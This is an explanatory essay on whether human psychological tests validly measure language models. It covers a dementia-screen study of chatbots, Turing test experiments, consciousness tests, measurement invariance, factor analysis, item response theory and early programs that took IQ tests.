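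Two of the six orientation points are for naming the place and the city. Four of the five chatbots lost both. Claude replied that the answer depended on where the user was, which Dayan and colleagues likened to the way patients with dementia turn a question back on the doctor. They also called it confabulation when chatbots said they were not physical beings, because the models run on servers in data centres. But a developer may run copies of one model in many data centres at once. A copy usually has no information about which one it is in, so "I have no location" may be the most accurate answer it can give.

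If those two points are added back, ChatGPT 4 and Claude each score 27 and are no longer "impaired". With the cut-off of 23 that the 2018 review recommended, they pass without any change to the scoring. Under either rule, only the two Gemini models score below the cut-off, mainly because they recalled none of the five words. It is odd to treat this as a sign of forgetting, because the words were still part of the model's input if they came earlier in the same conversation, and Gemini 1.5 produced four of them after a hint.

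### Why "impairment" and "decline" do not follow

When a patient scores 22 on the MoCA, the score is a reason to suspect impairment because many people with such scores turned out, on fuller examination, to be impaired. Nobody has diagnosed some language models as impaired and others as healthy by an independent method and then compared their MoCA scores. The test therefore has no known sensitivity or specificity for models, and there is no base rate of impairment among them to use. It is also unclear what a diagnosis would consist of, because mild cognitive impairment in a person is a loss relative to what that person could do before, and these chatbots may never have been able to draw a clock.

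Showing decline requires at least two tests of the same individual at different times. Dayan and colleagues tested each model at one period and compared models with different release dates. Gemini 1.0 scored six points below Gemini 1.5, and they remarked that this might indicate rapidly progressing dementia, since the two were less than a year apart in "age". But Gemini 1.0 was the earlier and weaker model, and its low score is no evidence that it had ever scored higher. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Age against the machine* pointed out that the paper used "impairment", which is a status, interchangeably with "decline", which is a process.

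The same problem arises in research on people. If 80-year-olds score lower than 50-year-olds when each group is tested once, part of the gap may come from differences in schooling between the generations. To measure how much ability people lose, researchers test the same people over several years. Doing this with a chatbot would be easy while the developer keeps the same version available, and we would expect no change, because a model does not wear out with use. A developer can still alter a product without changing its name, so repeated testing could detect a real drop in performance, but the drop would come from the update rather than from age.

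### The critics and the reply

Many news outlets reported the study as a straightforward discovery. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, had encouraged this with a press release titled *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*. The release mentioned the Christmas issue, which is known for light-hearted research, and the "essential differences" between brains and language models. It did not mention that the illness terms were a metaphor.

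Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows* reported other researchers' responses. Aya Awwad of Mass General Hospital in Boston objected that some abilities the MoCA tests, such as visuospatial reasoning and knowing where one is, do not fit a text-based system and have no bearing on clinical work it might do, such as summarising medical literature. Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou objected that nobody had tested the models more than once, and suggested testing them after major updates.

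Dayan replied that many critics had taken the framing too literally. The humour suited a Christmas issue, but the paper was seriously intended to question research that presents chatbots as full substitutes for doctors and to highlight how differently people and models process information. The paper had stated that it used illness terms only as metaphors.

This defence has some force, because the paper works as a parody of careless score reading. Chatbots had by then outscored doctors on many specialist exams, including the neurology boards, and some readers took the scores as evidence that chatbots could do a doctor's job. A reader who accepts that inference but laughs at the dementia diagnosis ought to have a reason for treating the two tests differently.

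But Dayan and colleagues went beyond parody, arguing that the results challenge the idea that AI will soon replace doctors, and that patients may doubt an AI examiner that itself shows signs of decline. The first claim needs evidence that a model's failure to draw a clock predicts poor clinical work. In people, disease tends to affect several abilities at once, but nobody showed that a chatbot's failures cluster this way. The paper's table suggests they don't, since ChatGPT 4 and Claude did badly at drawing but made no mistakes in attention, language or recall.

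The study does support a narrower finding, that in 2024 none of these chatbots could draw a clock face with the hands at ten past eleven when asked in this way. This finding doesn't require a reference diagnosis because it is about performance on a task.

Later tests found similar weaknesses in newer models but no consistent effect of "age". *Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models* reports three runs each of the MoCA, a clock-drawing test and the Mini-Mental State Examination (an older dementia screen) on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest but did not get full marks on the MoCA or the Mini-Mental. The hardest tasks were again drawing a clock and joining numbers and letters.

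Wen's master's thesis, *The AI Imitation Game* (2025), used a different screening test, the Self-Administered Gerocognitive Examination, adapted for text. GPT-4o scored 20 to 21 out of 22, while the newer GPT-5 variants scored only 15 to 17. By the BMJ paper's reasoning, the older model would be the cognitively healthier one. Wen's models also did poorly on dates, whereas all five chatbots in the BMJ study gave the correct date. A likely explanation is that some chat services insert today's date into the model's hidden instructions, in which case the question mostly tests whether the model was given the answer. Scores rose moderately when Wen told the models to think step by step, which suggests that some of the failures reflected performance rather than competence.

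### The Turing test as a detector

Unlike the dementia screen, the Turing test has reference cases. In the version that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and has to decide which is the human. The experimenter knows the answer, so can count how often judges are right. The judge is the detector, and a machine passes when the judge fails to identify it.

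*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as a judge and four as a judge's human partner. The judge chatted with both partners in a split-screen window for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

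Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If judges could not tell even ELIZA from a human, a pass by a modern model would show only that the judges were guessing.

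| Machine | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Judges were right 77% of the time against ELIZA, so they could tell some machines from people, but not the two persona models. A later experiment with 205 people and a fixed time of 15 minutes gave similar results. Judges chose GPT-5 with the persona prompt as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

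Judges should choose a perfect imitation of an ordinary person about half the time, but they chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer in those games, so the machine's messages did differ from people's in ways that affected the verdicts. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that some would beat most others in such a contest. They conclude that the test assesses how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a human, or clashes with the judge's idea of an AI, rather than assessing humanlikeness directly. For example, some judges picked ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

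This is a good reason not to read the percentages as a measurement. A scale of humanlikeness that ranks GPT-4.5 above most real people must be flawed. The scores are even less plausible as a scale of intelligence. They put GPT-4o level with a program from the 1960s, and GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers told it to be shy and use slang. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Judges who said they chose a partner as the human because it lacked knowledge were among the most accurate, so a machine can lose by knowing too much. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness and that raw intelligence is no longer the issue.

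A detector's accuracy also depends on the conditions of use. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise the Jones and Bergen design because people switched between judge and witness, received no bonus for a correct verdict and took no quiz to check that they understood the task. They also regard any machine score above 50% as a sign that an experiment has gone wrong. Their own experiment compared two formats using Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. In the simple format, each person chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced format, the judge compared a human and a machine for five minutes, after a quiz and with a bonus for a correct verdict. When the model was prompted to act human, judges were right in 18 of 41 simple tests (44%) and 22 of 31 enhanced ones (71%).

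Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, format, quiz and payment all at once, so comparing the simple and enhanced formats can't show which changes mattered. In the simple format, every partner was a machine, so a judge who answered "AI" every time would have scored 100%. The results from that format give the judges' sensitivity but not their specificity, because there were no human partners to mistake for machines. The enhanced format avoids this problem because each judge had to choose between one human and one machine.

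Their more general point, that a pass applies to a particular kind of judge under particular conditions, still holds. They cite an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues in which judges had no time limit and identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. That was an older model, so the time limit may not explain the difference, and the 15-minute experiment by Jones and Bergen suggests that a little more time is not enough. Neither result settles how well trained judges with money at stake would do. Researchers can test this because the true identity of every partner is on record. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has already turned 557 pairs of the Jones and Bergen dialogues into a benchmark for testing automated judges.

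### Tests for consciousness

Nobody has a comparable record of who is conscious. For healthy adults, researchers rely on self-reports. People can describe what they see while awake, and when woken from sleep they can say whether they were dreaming. These reports are fallible, but few people doubt them enough to reject healthy adults as reference cases.

In 2016, Casarotto and colleagues used such reports to validate a test that requires no answer from the patient. They stimulated the brain with a magnetic pulse and calculated how complex the resulting electrical activity was. Their reference group was 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say at the time or afterwards whether they had been having experiences. One cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. They then tested patients who could not communicate. Of 38 patients who showed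 slight behavioural signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off, as did nine of 43 who showed no such signs.

The test would be most useful for those nine patients, but nobody can directly check its results for them. They may have been conscious with no means of showing it, or their injuries may have broken the link between complex activity and experience. Classifying them as false positives or successes requires an assumption about whether behaviour or the test is the better guide.

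The study of brain responses to commands described earlier has a similar gap. Its 38% response rate among patients who visibly followed commands estimates sensitivity, since those patients were clearly aware. Estimating specificity would require similar patients known to be unaware, and a lack of movement does not show that a patient is unaware.

In *Tests for Consciousness in Humans and Beyond* (2024), Tim Bayne and colleagues point out that most existing tests are of limited use and that none exist for many of the groups where the need is greatest. They propose describing each test by its target population, its sensitivity, its specificity and how much confidence it warrants. One strategy they discuss is to begin with clear cases and look for several signs of consciousness that occur together. Researchers would then extend the tests gradually to less certain cases, revising them in the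 process. If independent tests keep agreeing as the population changes, that is some evidence that they are detecting the same thing.

This is close to how Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists should validate a test of anxiety, and it may work for patients with brain injuries, who have the same kind of brain as the reference cases. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the magnetic-pulse test needs a brain and the tests a model can take depend on language. A model that has learned from billions of human sentences about experience can produce similar sentences whether or not it has experiences. Its report that it is conscious therefore can't be used the way a healthy adult's report is, and neither can a denial, since developers can train a model to give one.

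The strategy may also be biased, because tests that must first agree with human cases could miss consciousness that takes an unfamiliar form. Researchers could instead start from a theory of what produces consciousness and look for that process inside the machine. However, the theories disagree, and the evidence for them comes largely from people who can report what they experience.

The meaning of a positive result also depends on the base rate. If a consciousness test for AI systems had the MoCA's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.87, a positive result should raise a person's estimate that a given model is conscious from 1% to about 7%, or from 50% to about 87%. For dementia, doctors can narrow such a disagreement by counting diagnosed cases in the population. There are no confirmed cases of consciousness in AI systems, so researchers can't estimate a base rate this way or establish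 the test's sensitivity and specificity.

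## How can one tell whether a test measures the same thing in people and in models?

Psychologists faced this question long before language models existed, because it comes up whenever a test designed for one group of people is used with another. Suppose students in two countries fill in the same shyness questionnaire, and those in the second country score higher on average. They may be shyer, the translator may have made one question milder, or students there may be readier to choose the top answer. The averages can't show which explanation is right, so a researcher has to compare how the two groups answer individual questions.

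Averages are even less useful when one group consists of language models. Sühr and colleagues point out that in one reference sample, people's average scores on the five main personality traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. A model that scores near the middle of the scale for any reason will therefore look human.

### Meredith's definition and the linear model

The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. A test is invariant with respect to a group if

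$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every trait level and every possible score. Here $X$ is the test taker's answers, $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is the trait, $y$ is a particular level of it, and $g$ is the group. $F$ is the distribution, which gives the probability of each possible result. In words, once we know someone's trait level, learning whether they are a person or a model tells us nothing more about how they will score. The two groups may still have different average scores, provided that the whole difference comes from the trait.

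Nobody can observe $\xi$ directly, so researchers need a further assumption about how it produces answers. The usual one is a straight line for each item $i$:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

- $X_i$ is the answer to the item, for instance a number from 1 to 5.
- $\alpha_i$ is the intercept, the average answer from someone whose trait level is zero.
- $\lambda_i$ is the loading, the amount by which the average answer rises when the trait rises by one unit.
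- $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, meaning everything else that affects the answer.

Suppose that for the item "I enjoy parties", people have an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.8, while models have an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.1. Leaving out the noise, the average answers are:

| Trait level | Person's answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
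| 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

A score of 3.4 means a trait level of 3 in a person, because $(3.4 - 1)/0.8 = 3$, but a level of 4 in a model, because $(3.4 - 3)/0.1 = 4$. The item also measures the trait much less precisely in models. Noise of half a point in the score shifts the estimated trait level by about 0.6 for a person and by 5 for a model, which is more than the whole range in the table.

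Psychologists distinguish levels of invariance by how much of this equation is the same in both groups. Each level includes the requirements of the one above it.

| Level | What is the same in both groups | What a researcher can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | The general structure of the test, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings | Differences in trait within one group with differences within the other, and the trait's links to outside variables |
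| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts | Trait levels across the groups |

The party item fails at the second level. If both groups had a loading of 0.8 but models had an intercept of 1.6, it would fail only at the third. A gap of 0.8 points would then mean a difference of one trait level, whether between two models or two people. But a score of 3.4 would mean a level of 3 in a person and 2.25 in a model, so nobody could tell from the scores whether the model or the person was more sociable. Meredith's definition is stricter than all three levels because it also requires the noise to have the same distribution in both groups.

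### Comparing how the answers hang together

Factor analysis examines the correlations between a test's items. Lin writes that if a questionnaire measures extraversion and neuroticism as two separate traits, the extraversion items should correlate more highly with one another than with the neuroticism items. An exploratory analysis finds groups of items in the data, while a confirmatory analysis checks how well the data fit the structure that the test's makers proposed.

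To test for invariance, a researcher fits the proposed structure to both groups at once, letting each group have its own loadings and intercepts. The researcher then forces the loadings to be equal across groups and checks how much worse the fit gets. If it hardly changes, the researcher forces the intercepts to be equal too. If the fit gets much worse at either step, the groups differ in the loadings or intercepts constrained at that step, and the researcher can often trace the difference to particular items.

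The method can detect items that are biased relative to the others, but not a bias that affects all the items in the same way. The trait has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher must fix them, often by assuming that one item works identically in both groups. Suppose that training has made models answer every extraversion item as though they were more extraverted than they are, by the same amount each time. All the intercepts would shift together, and models would appear more extraverted in the results.

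Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people's answers on two established personality questionnaires with those of three language models. They could not interpret the results of their confirmatory analysis for the models, and the structures they found in the models' answers did not resemble the human ones. They concluded that the questionnaires do not measure similar traits in models, and that models may not have these traits at all.

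The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a failure to find the human factors may mean either that a model's answers have no stable structure or that they have a different one. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by dropping the human traits. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that language models do, gave them to 25 models and used factor analysis to find the traits in their answers. The self-reports still did not predict how the models behaved. This makes it less likely that a poor choice of human traits was the only problem, although 25 models are very few for an analysis of 300 items.

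### When is a factor structure similar enough?

Researchers often sum up the comparison in one number, Tucker's $\varphi$ (phi), which compares the loadings in the two groups:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum \lambda_i \lambda_i'}{\sqrt{\sum \lambda_i^2 \cdot \sum \lambda_i'^2}}$$

The loadings without a dash come from one group and those with a dash from the other. If the two sets are proportional, $\varphi$ is 1. By convention, a value of 0.85 or more counts as fair similarity.

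That threshold is easier to reach than it looks. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in people, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in models. The order is exactly reversed, so the item with the highest loading in people has the lowest in models. Yet $\varphi$ is $1.64/1.74$, or 0.94. $\varphi$ is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of roughly similar size, which is true of most well-made scales.

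In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to questionnaires about work, and asked 37 language models to answer as particular people from that sample would. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, they compared each model's $\varphi$ with the values produced by randomly shuffling the items, which destroys any real match. For ten of the models, $\varphi$ was within the range that shuffling alone produces.

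A value of $\varphi$ therefore needs to be compared with both chance and people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up, reports the comparison with people for 47 language models and four questionnaires. The typical model's $\varphi$ was 0.82, compared with 0.97 for the real answers of the 100 people the models were imitating.

The models' answers were also too consistent. The average correlation between two items was 0.36 in the typical model and 0.25 in the same 100 people. In a ten-item questionnaire, that difference alone would raise the usual estimate of reliability from 0.77 to 0.85. An analyst who looked only at reliability would think the questionnaire worked better on models than on people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found that a statistical formula that was fitted to other employees' answers and used no language model matched the human data about as well as the best model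 (0.82 against 0.81 on their overall index).

All these models were playing employees, so the results don't measure a model's own engagement at work. The problem with the threshold comes from the formula and would also arise if the models answered as themselves.

### Comparing single questions

Two groups can also do equally well on an exam while finding different questions hard. An item shows differential item functioning if people with the same overall ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, arithmetic problems written in difficult English are harder for children still learning the language than for fluent children who are equally good at arithmetic. Exam boards routinely look for such items and remove them.

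Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied the method to chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-question school chemistry test that 931 students had taken and the 40-question mathematics part of a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 human results. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered both tests 20 times in separate sessions.

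Their main method estimates the probability of a correct answer to each question as follows:

$$\text{logit}\,P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (R \times G)$$

The logit transforms a probability so that a straight line can describe it. $R$ is the number of other questions the test taker got right, which stands in for ability, and $G$ is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If $\beta_2$ is not zero, chatbots and students of equal ability perform differently on this question. If $\beta_3$ is not zero, the size or direction of the gap depends on their ability.

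On the chemistry test, the students answered 71% of the questions correctly on average and the chatbots 76%. The similar totals hid large differences:

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (particle diagram) | 92% | 48% |
| 15 (gas volumes) | 78% | 37% |
| 17 (conservation of mass) | 48% | 98% |
| 19 (oxidation and reduction) | 37% | 80% |

The method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 mathematics questions. Two chemistry experts thought the chatbots did well where a formal rule gave the answer, even when students tend to fall for a misconception. They thought the chatbots did badly on diagrams that leave things out by convention, and on long calculations with subtly worded conditions. A total score on this test therefore reflects a different mixture of skills in a chatbot than in a student.

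Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by rerunning the analysis 50 times with random groups of 60 students in place of the chatbots. The logistic method never flagged a question on the mathematics exam. On the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged three questions, all of which were poor at separating strong students from weak ones, so the researchers recommend leaving out such questions. Mantel–Haenszel, an older and simpler method, raised many more false alarms. For all 20 questions that both methods flagged, they also disagreed about which group the question favoured, which suggests that someone reversed one set of labels. The raw results fit the logistic version, in which question 6 favours students.

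The check has a weakness, because the 60 students are separate people, whereas the chatbot group contained only six models answering repeatedly. A closer imitation would take six students' answers and copy each set 20 times with small changes. The analysis would then probably flag more questions, since any peculiarity of one student would appear 20 times.

Matching on the other questions has the same blind spot as factor analysis. If a chatbot has seen the entire exam during training, its score on the other questions goes up too, so the analysis will treat it as a very able student and may flag nothing.

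### Is a model an individual or a population?

Factor analysis and tests for differential item functioning both describe how test takers differ from one another, so they need many test takers. It is not obvious what should count as a single test taker among language models, and researchers have tried three answers.

The simplest way to collect many sets of answers from a model is to run it many times with some randomness in its replies. But if the model is a single individual, the differences between its runs are what classical test theory calls error, and their structure need not resemble that of the differences between individuals. Among people, faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice. But any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Someone who studied one typist for a thousand days would therefore find the opposite relation to someone who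 studied a thousand typists for one day. The factors in a human questionnaire are derived from differences between people, so a thousand runs of one model are the wrong kind of data to compare with them.

A second answer treats the model as a population. It has learned from text by millions of people and can write in many of their voices, so a researcher gives it a different character for each run. This increases the variation between runs, but the variation comes from the researcher's choice of characters. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that varying the prompts in this way did not produce the random individual differences that factor analysis needs. Any structure that appears may reflect what the model has learned about how human traits go together, just as a novelist's answers to the questionnaire for a hundred characters would reflect the novelist's knowledge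 of people.

The third answer is to count each model as one individual and test many models. This comes closest to what psychologists do with people, and it suits claims such as "this model is more agreeable than that one". It requires enough models that differ from each other.

### Few models, and many of them related

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) takes this third approach. It examines what structure emerges when a range of models answer questionnaires made for people, without assuming that the human factors will reappear.

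Samples of models are often small, so estimated correlations can be far from their true values. With the 25 models that Contreras tested, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about −0.11 to 0.62. A 40-item questionnaire has 780 correlations between pairs of items, and factor analysis uses all of them.

Those calculations also assume that the test takers are independent, and models of one family are not. A developer may build several from the same training data, or release a large model and then train smaller ones on its output. Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

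$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of results, $m$ the number from each family and $\rho$ the correlation between results from the same family. The formula applies to repeated runs as well. Six chatbots that answer 20 times each give 120 results, but if runs of the same chatbot correlate at 0.9, they carry about as much information as seven independent test takers.

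AI benchmarks have the opposite shape to most human exams, with few test takers and a great many questions. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of results on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, which cover 48 models and 12,257 questions. This creates trouble for item response theory, a family of statistical models that exam boards use to estimate people's ability and the properties of each question together. A common version is

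$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates test takers with ability above $b$ from those below it. In this framework, a question functions differently in people and models if its $a$ or $b$ differs between them, so checking for this requires good estimates of both parameters in each group.

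Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether benchmark data can provide them. They generated artificial results from realistic question properties and capability distributions taken from six benchmarks, so they knew the true values in advance. They then tried to recover those values with four estimation tools, across 18,000 combinations of conditions. The classical tools could become too slow or computationally demanding to run on large benchmarks. The faster tools could run, but their estimates of question properties and their rankings of models could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' capabilities did not follow a bell curve. Real models often form clusters, such as an older and a newer generation, as the six chatbots that took the chemistry test did.

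More data does not always solve the problem. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares human and model-generated answers to a questionnaire with four answer categories. On the items about using a PC, people chose the lowest category in 21.5% of their answers and the models in 0.18%. On three items the models never chose it. The statistical program could not reach a stable solution for the models' data with all four categories, because the data didn't show where the boundary between the lowest two should be. A researcher then can't test whether that boundary is the same in people and models.

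### A common factor that may be size

When researchers collect enough models, one factor usually dominates. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that models that did well on one of 12 tests tended to do well on the rest, although a single factor alone did not fit the data well. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor explained 75% of the variance.

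These results resemble a well-known finding in psychology, that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor behind this general intelligence, or $g$. The resemblance alone doesn't show that models have it too.

A common factor can arise without a common ability. If we gave children aged 5 to 15 a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test and a race, and also recorded their shoe size, all four results would correlate strongly. Factor analysis would find one large factor, which would mostly reflect age. Makers of IQ tests avoid this by comparing each child with others of the same age.

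For language models, the counterpart of age is scale, meaning the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor analysis of benchmark results therefore tends to recover little more than model size. By contrast, researchers who predict performance from scale leave out measurement error and mistake the quirks of particular benchmarks for capabilities.

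Kearns proposes a model that includes both. In a simplified form it has two steps:

$$\theta = \gamma \cdot \log(\text{size}) + \zeta \qquad\qquad X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \theta + \varepsilon_i$$

In the first, size affects a capability $\theta$ with strength $\gamma$, and $\zeta$ is whatever makes a model better or worse than its size predicts. In the second, the capability affects the score on each benchmark, along with some error. The full statistical model has several capabilities. Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results for openly available models. Once the analysis included the number of parameters, the dominant factor disappeared. The full model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis after allowing for its complexity, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the methods based on scale.

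The dominant factor may still be an ability even though it follows model size, just as vocabulary is an ability that grows with age in children. However, it is not evidence that models have the same $g$ as people. Among adults, $g$ describes differences that remain between individuals of similar age and schooling, so the comparable evidence would come from models of similar size. Researchers can't easily collect this evidence for the strongest commercial models, because companies usually keep the models' sizes secret.

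### What invariance can and cannot settle

Human tests often fail to meet full invariance when psychologists compare countries or languages. Psychologists can sometimes still make the comparison if a few items work the same way in both groups. They use those items as anchors and let the others differ, which is called partial invariance. Critics of human-comparison tests should accept partial invariance for models too, but someone has to find the anchor items first.

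Some uses also need no invariance between people and models. A school that wants to know which exam questions a chatbot can answer only has to check its answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared models only with each other. Working with the UK's AI Security Institute, they fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. These factors don't have to be human traits to be useful for comparing models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions could replace the whole set.

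Even this use requires that the questions work the same way across models, and they may not. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, an older knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model with extra training in law can get a higher total score than a model that is better at chemistry, although there is no reason to think knowledge of law is a better sign of general intelligence than knowledge of chemistry.

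Invariance is necessary for any claim that a model has more or less of a trait than people do, but it does not show that the test measures the right trait. For example, a supposed reasoning test that really measures vocabulary will be invariant if it measures vocabulary in the same way in people and in models. A failed check is also ambiguous because, as Sühr and colleagues note, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups, if models have it at all.

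For some traits the question may have no answer. The loading in the linear model is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, \xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$$

which is the extent to which answers and trait vary together, divided by how much the trait varies. Suppose that no existing model has any fear of death. The trait is then zero in all of them, its variance is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. There is no loading to compare with the human one. The models' answers to questions about death could still differ, because developers train them to talk about the subject in different ways, and those answers could correlate well enough for factor analysis to find a clear factor. Nothing in the correlations would tell the researcher that this factor was a style of talking and not a fear.

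## Do high scores on intelligence tests and exams show human-like ability?

During the Second World War, the British armed forces used Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern, to help select recruits. Few military jobs involve completing patterns, but the test could still be useful because people who do well on it also tend to do well on many other mental tasks.

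The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed general intelligence, or $g$, to explain this pattern. Yang and Kunda (2023) explain in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* that scores on Raven's matrices correlate highly with scores on other common intelligence tests. For this reason, many psychologists consider the matrices the best intelligence test that uses a single kind of question.

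Suppose scores on a puzzle test and a vocabulary test correlate at 0.6 among adults. Someone with a puzzle IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average. Our best guess for that person's vocabulary score is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ standard deviations above average, or 118 on the same scale. The guess will be wrong for many individuals, but it is better than assuming everyone is average. It depends entirely on the 0.6 correlation, which was measured in people, and a program written to solve the puzzles may have no vocabulary at all.

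### Simple programs with ordinary IQs

Programs have solved IQ questions since the 1960s. Thomas Evans wrote one for geometric analogies, in which shape A is to shape B as shape C is to one of five others. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program did about as well as a typical American student in 9th or 12th grade, depending on the version.

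*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a student project of about 960 lines of code that answered several types of IQ test question. The program identified each question's type by searching for keywords such as "number" and "sequence". Given 3, 6, 12, 24, it checked whether the numbers followed one of a few common rules, such as doubling, and calculated the next one. For puzzles about completing words, it searched a word list. It could not handle pictures, codes or odd-one-out questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score that random guessing would earn on average on those questions. They also retyped most of the questions in a format the program could read.

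One program averaged 96 on 12 IQ tests, close to the human average of about 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but about 60 on two others. A gap of 50 points between IQ tests would be very unusual in a person. The program could answer only a few types of question, so its score depended on how many of those a test included. Ohlsson and colleagues also doubt that all 12 tests had careful norms. Despite the program's near-average score, nobody thinks it has roughly average intelligence, since it has no knowledge of the world and can't hold a conversation.

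### The verbal IQ of a four-year-old

In 2013, Ohlsson and colleagues released a preliminary report titled *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*. The system was ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts that web users contributed, such as "a fawn is a deer". The test was the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, which psychologists use with children up to age seven.

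The researchers had to write just under 500 lines of code for ConceptNet to take the test. The code turned each question into a database search and picked the highest-rated answer. For a question beginning with "why", for instance, it accepted only facts about causes, uses and goals. Ohlsson, a psychologist, then marked the answers by the official rules. The average four-year-old scores 10 on each part, with a standard deviation of 3.

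| Part of the test | Example of the kind of question | ConceptNet, scored as a four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ___ | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word reasoning | Guess the thing from up to three clues | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

The standard combination of three parts gave a verbal IQ of 100. However, an IQ compares a child with others of the same age, and the researchers had to choose an age for ConceptNet. The same answers gave an IQ of 88 when scored as a five-year-old's and 72 when scored as a seven-year-old's. The result also depended on which parts were combined. Scored as a four-year-old, ConceptNet ranked at the 79th percentile on its best three parts and at the 21st on its worst three.

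ConceptNet's mistakes were unlike a child's. One practice question described an animal that has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat. Its top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Asked why we put on sunscreen in summer, ConceptNet returned "used for box".

*Computerworld* reported that ConceptNet was as smart as a four-year-old, and other outlets ran similar headlines. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2018) called these headlines absurd. A four-year-old can make up stories, chat, invent words and learn language very quickly, and ConceptNet could do none of these things. Davis argued that an AI program has no mental age, because no human has ever had its mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

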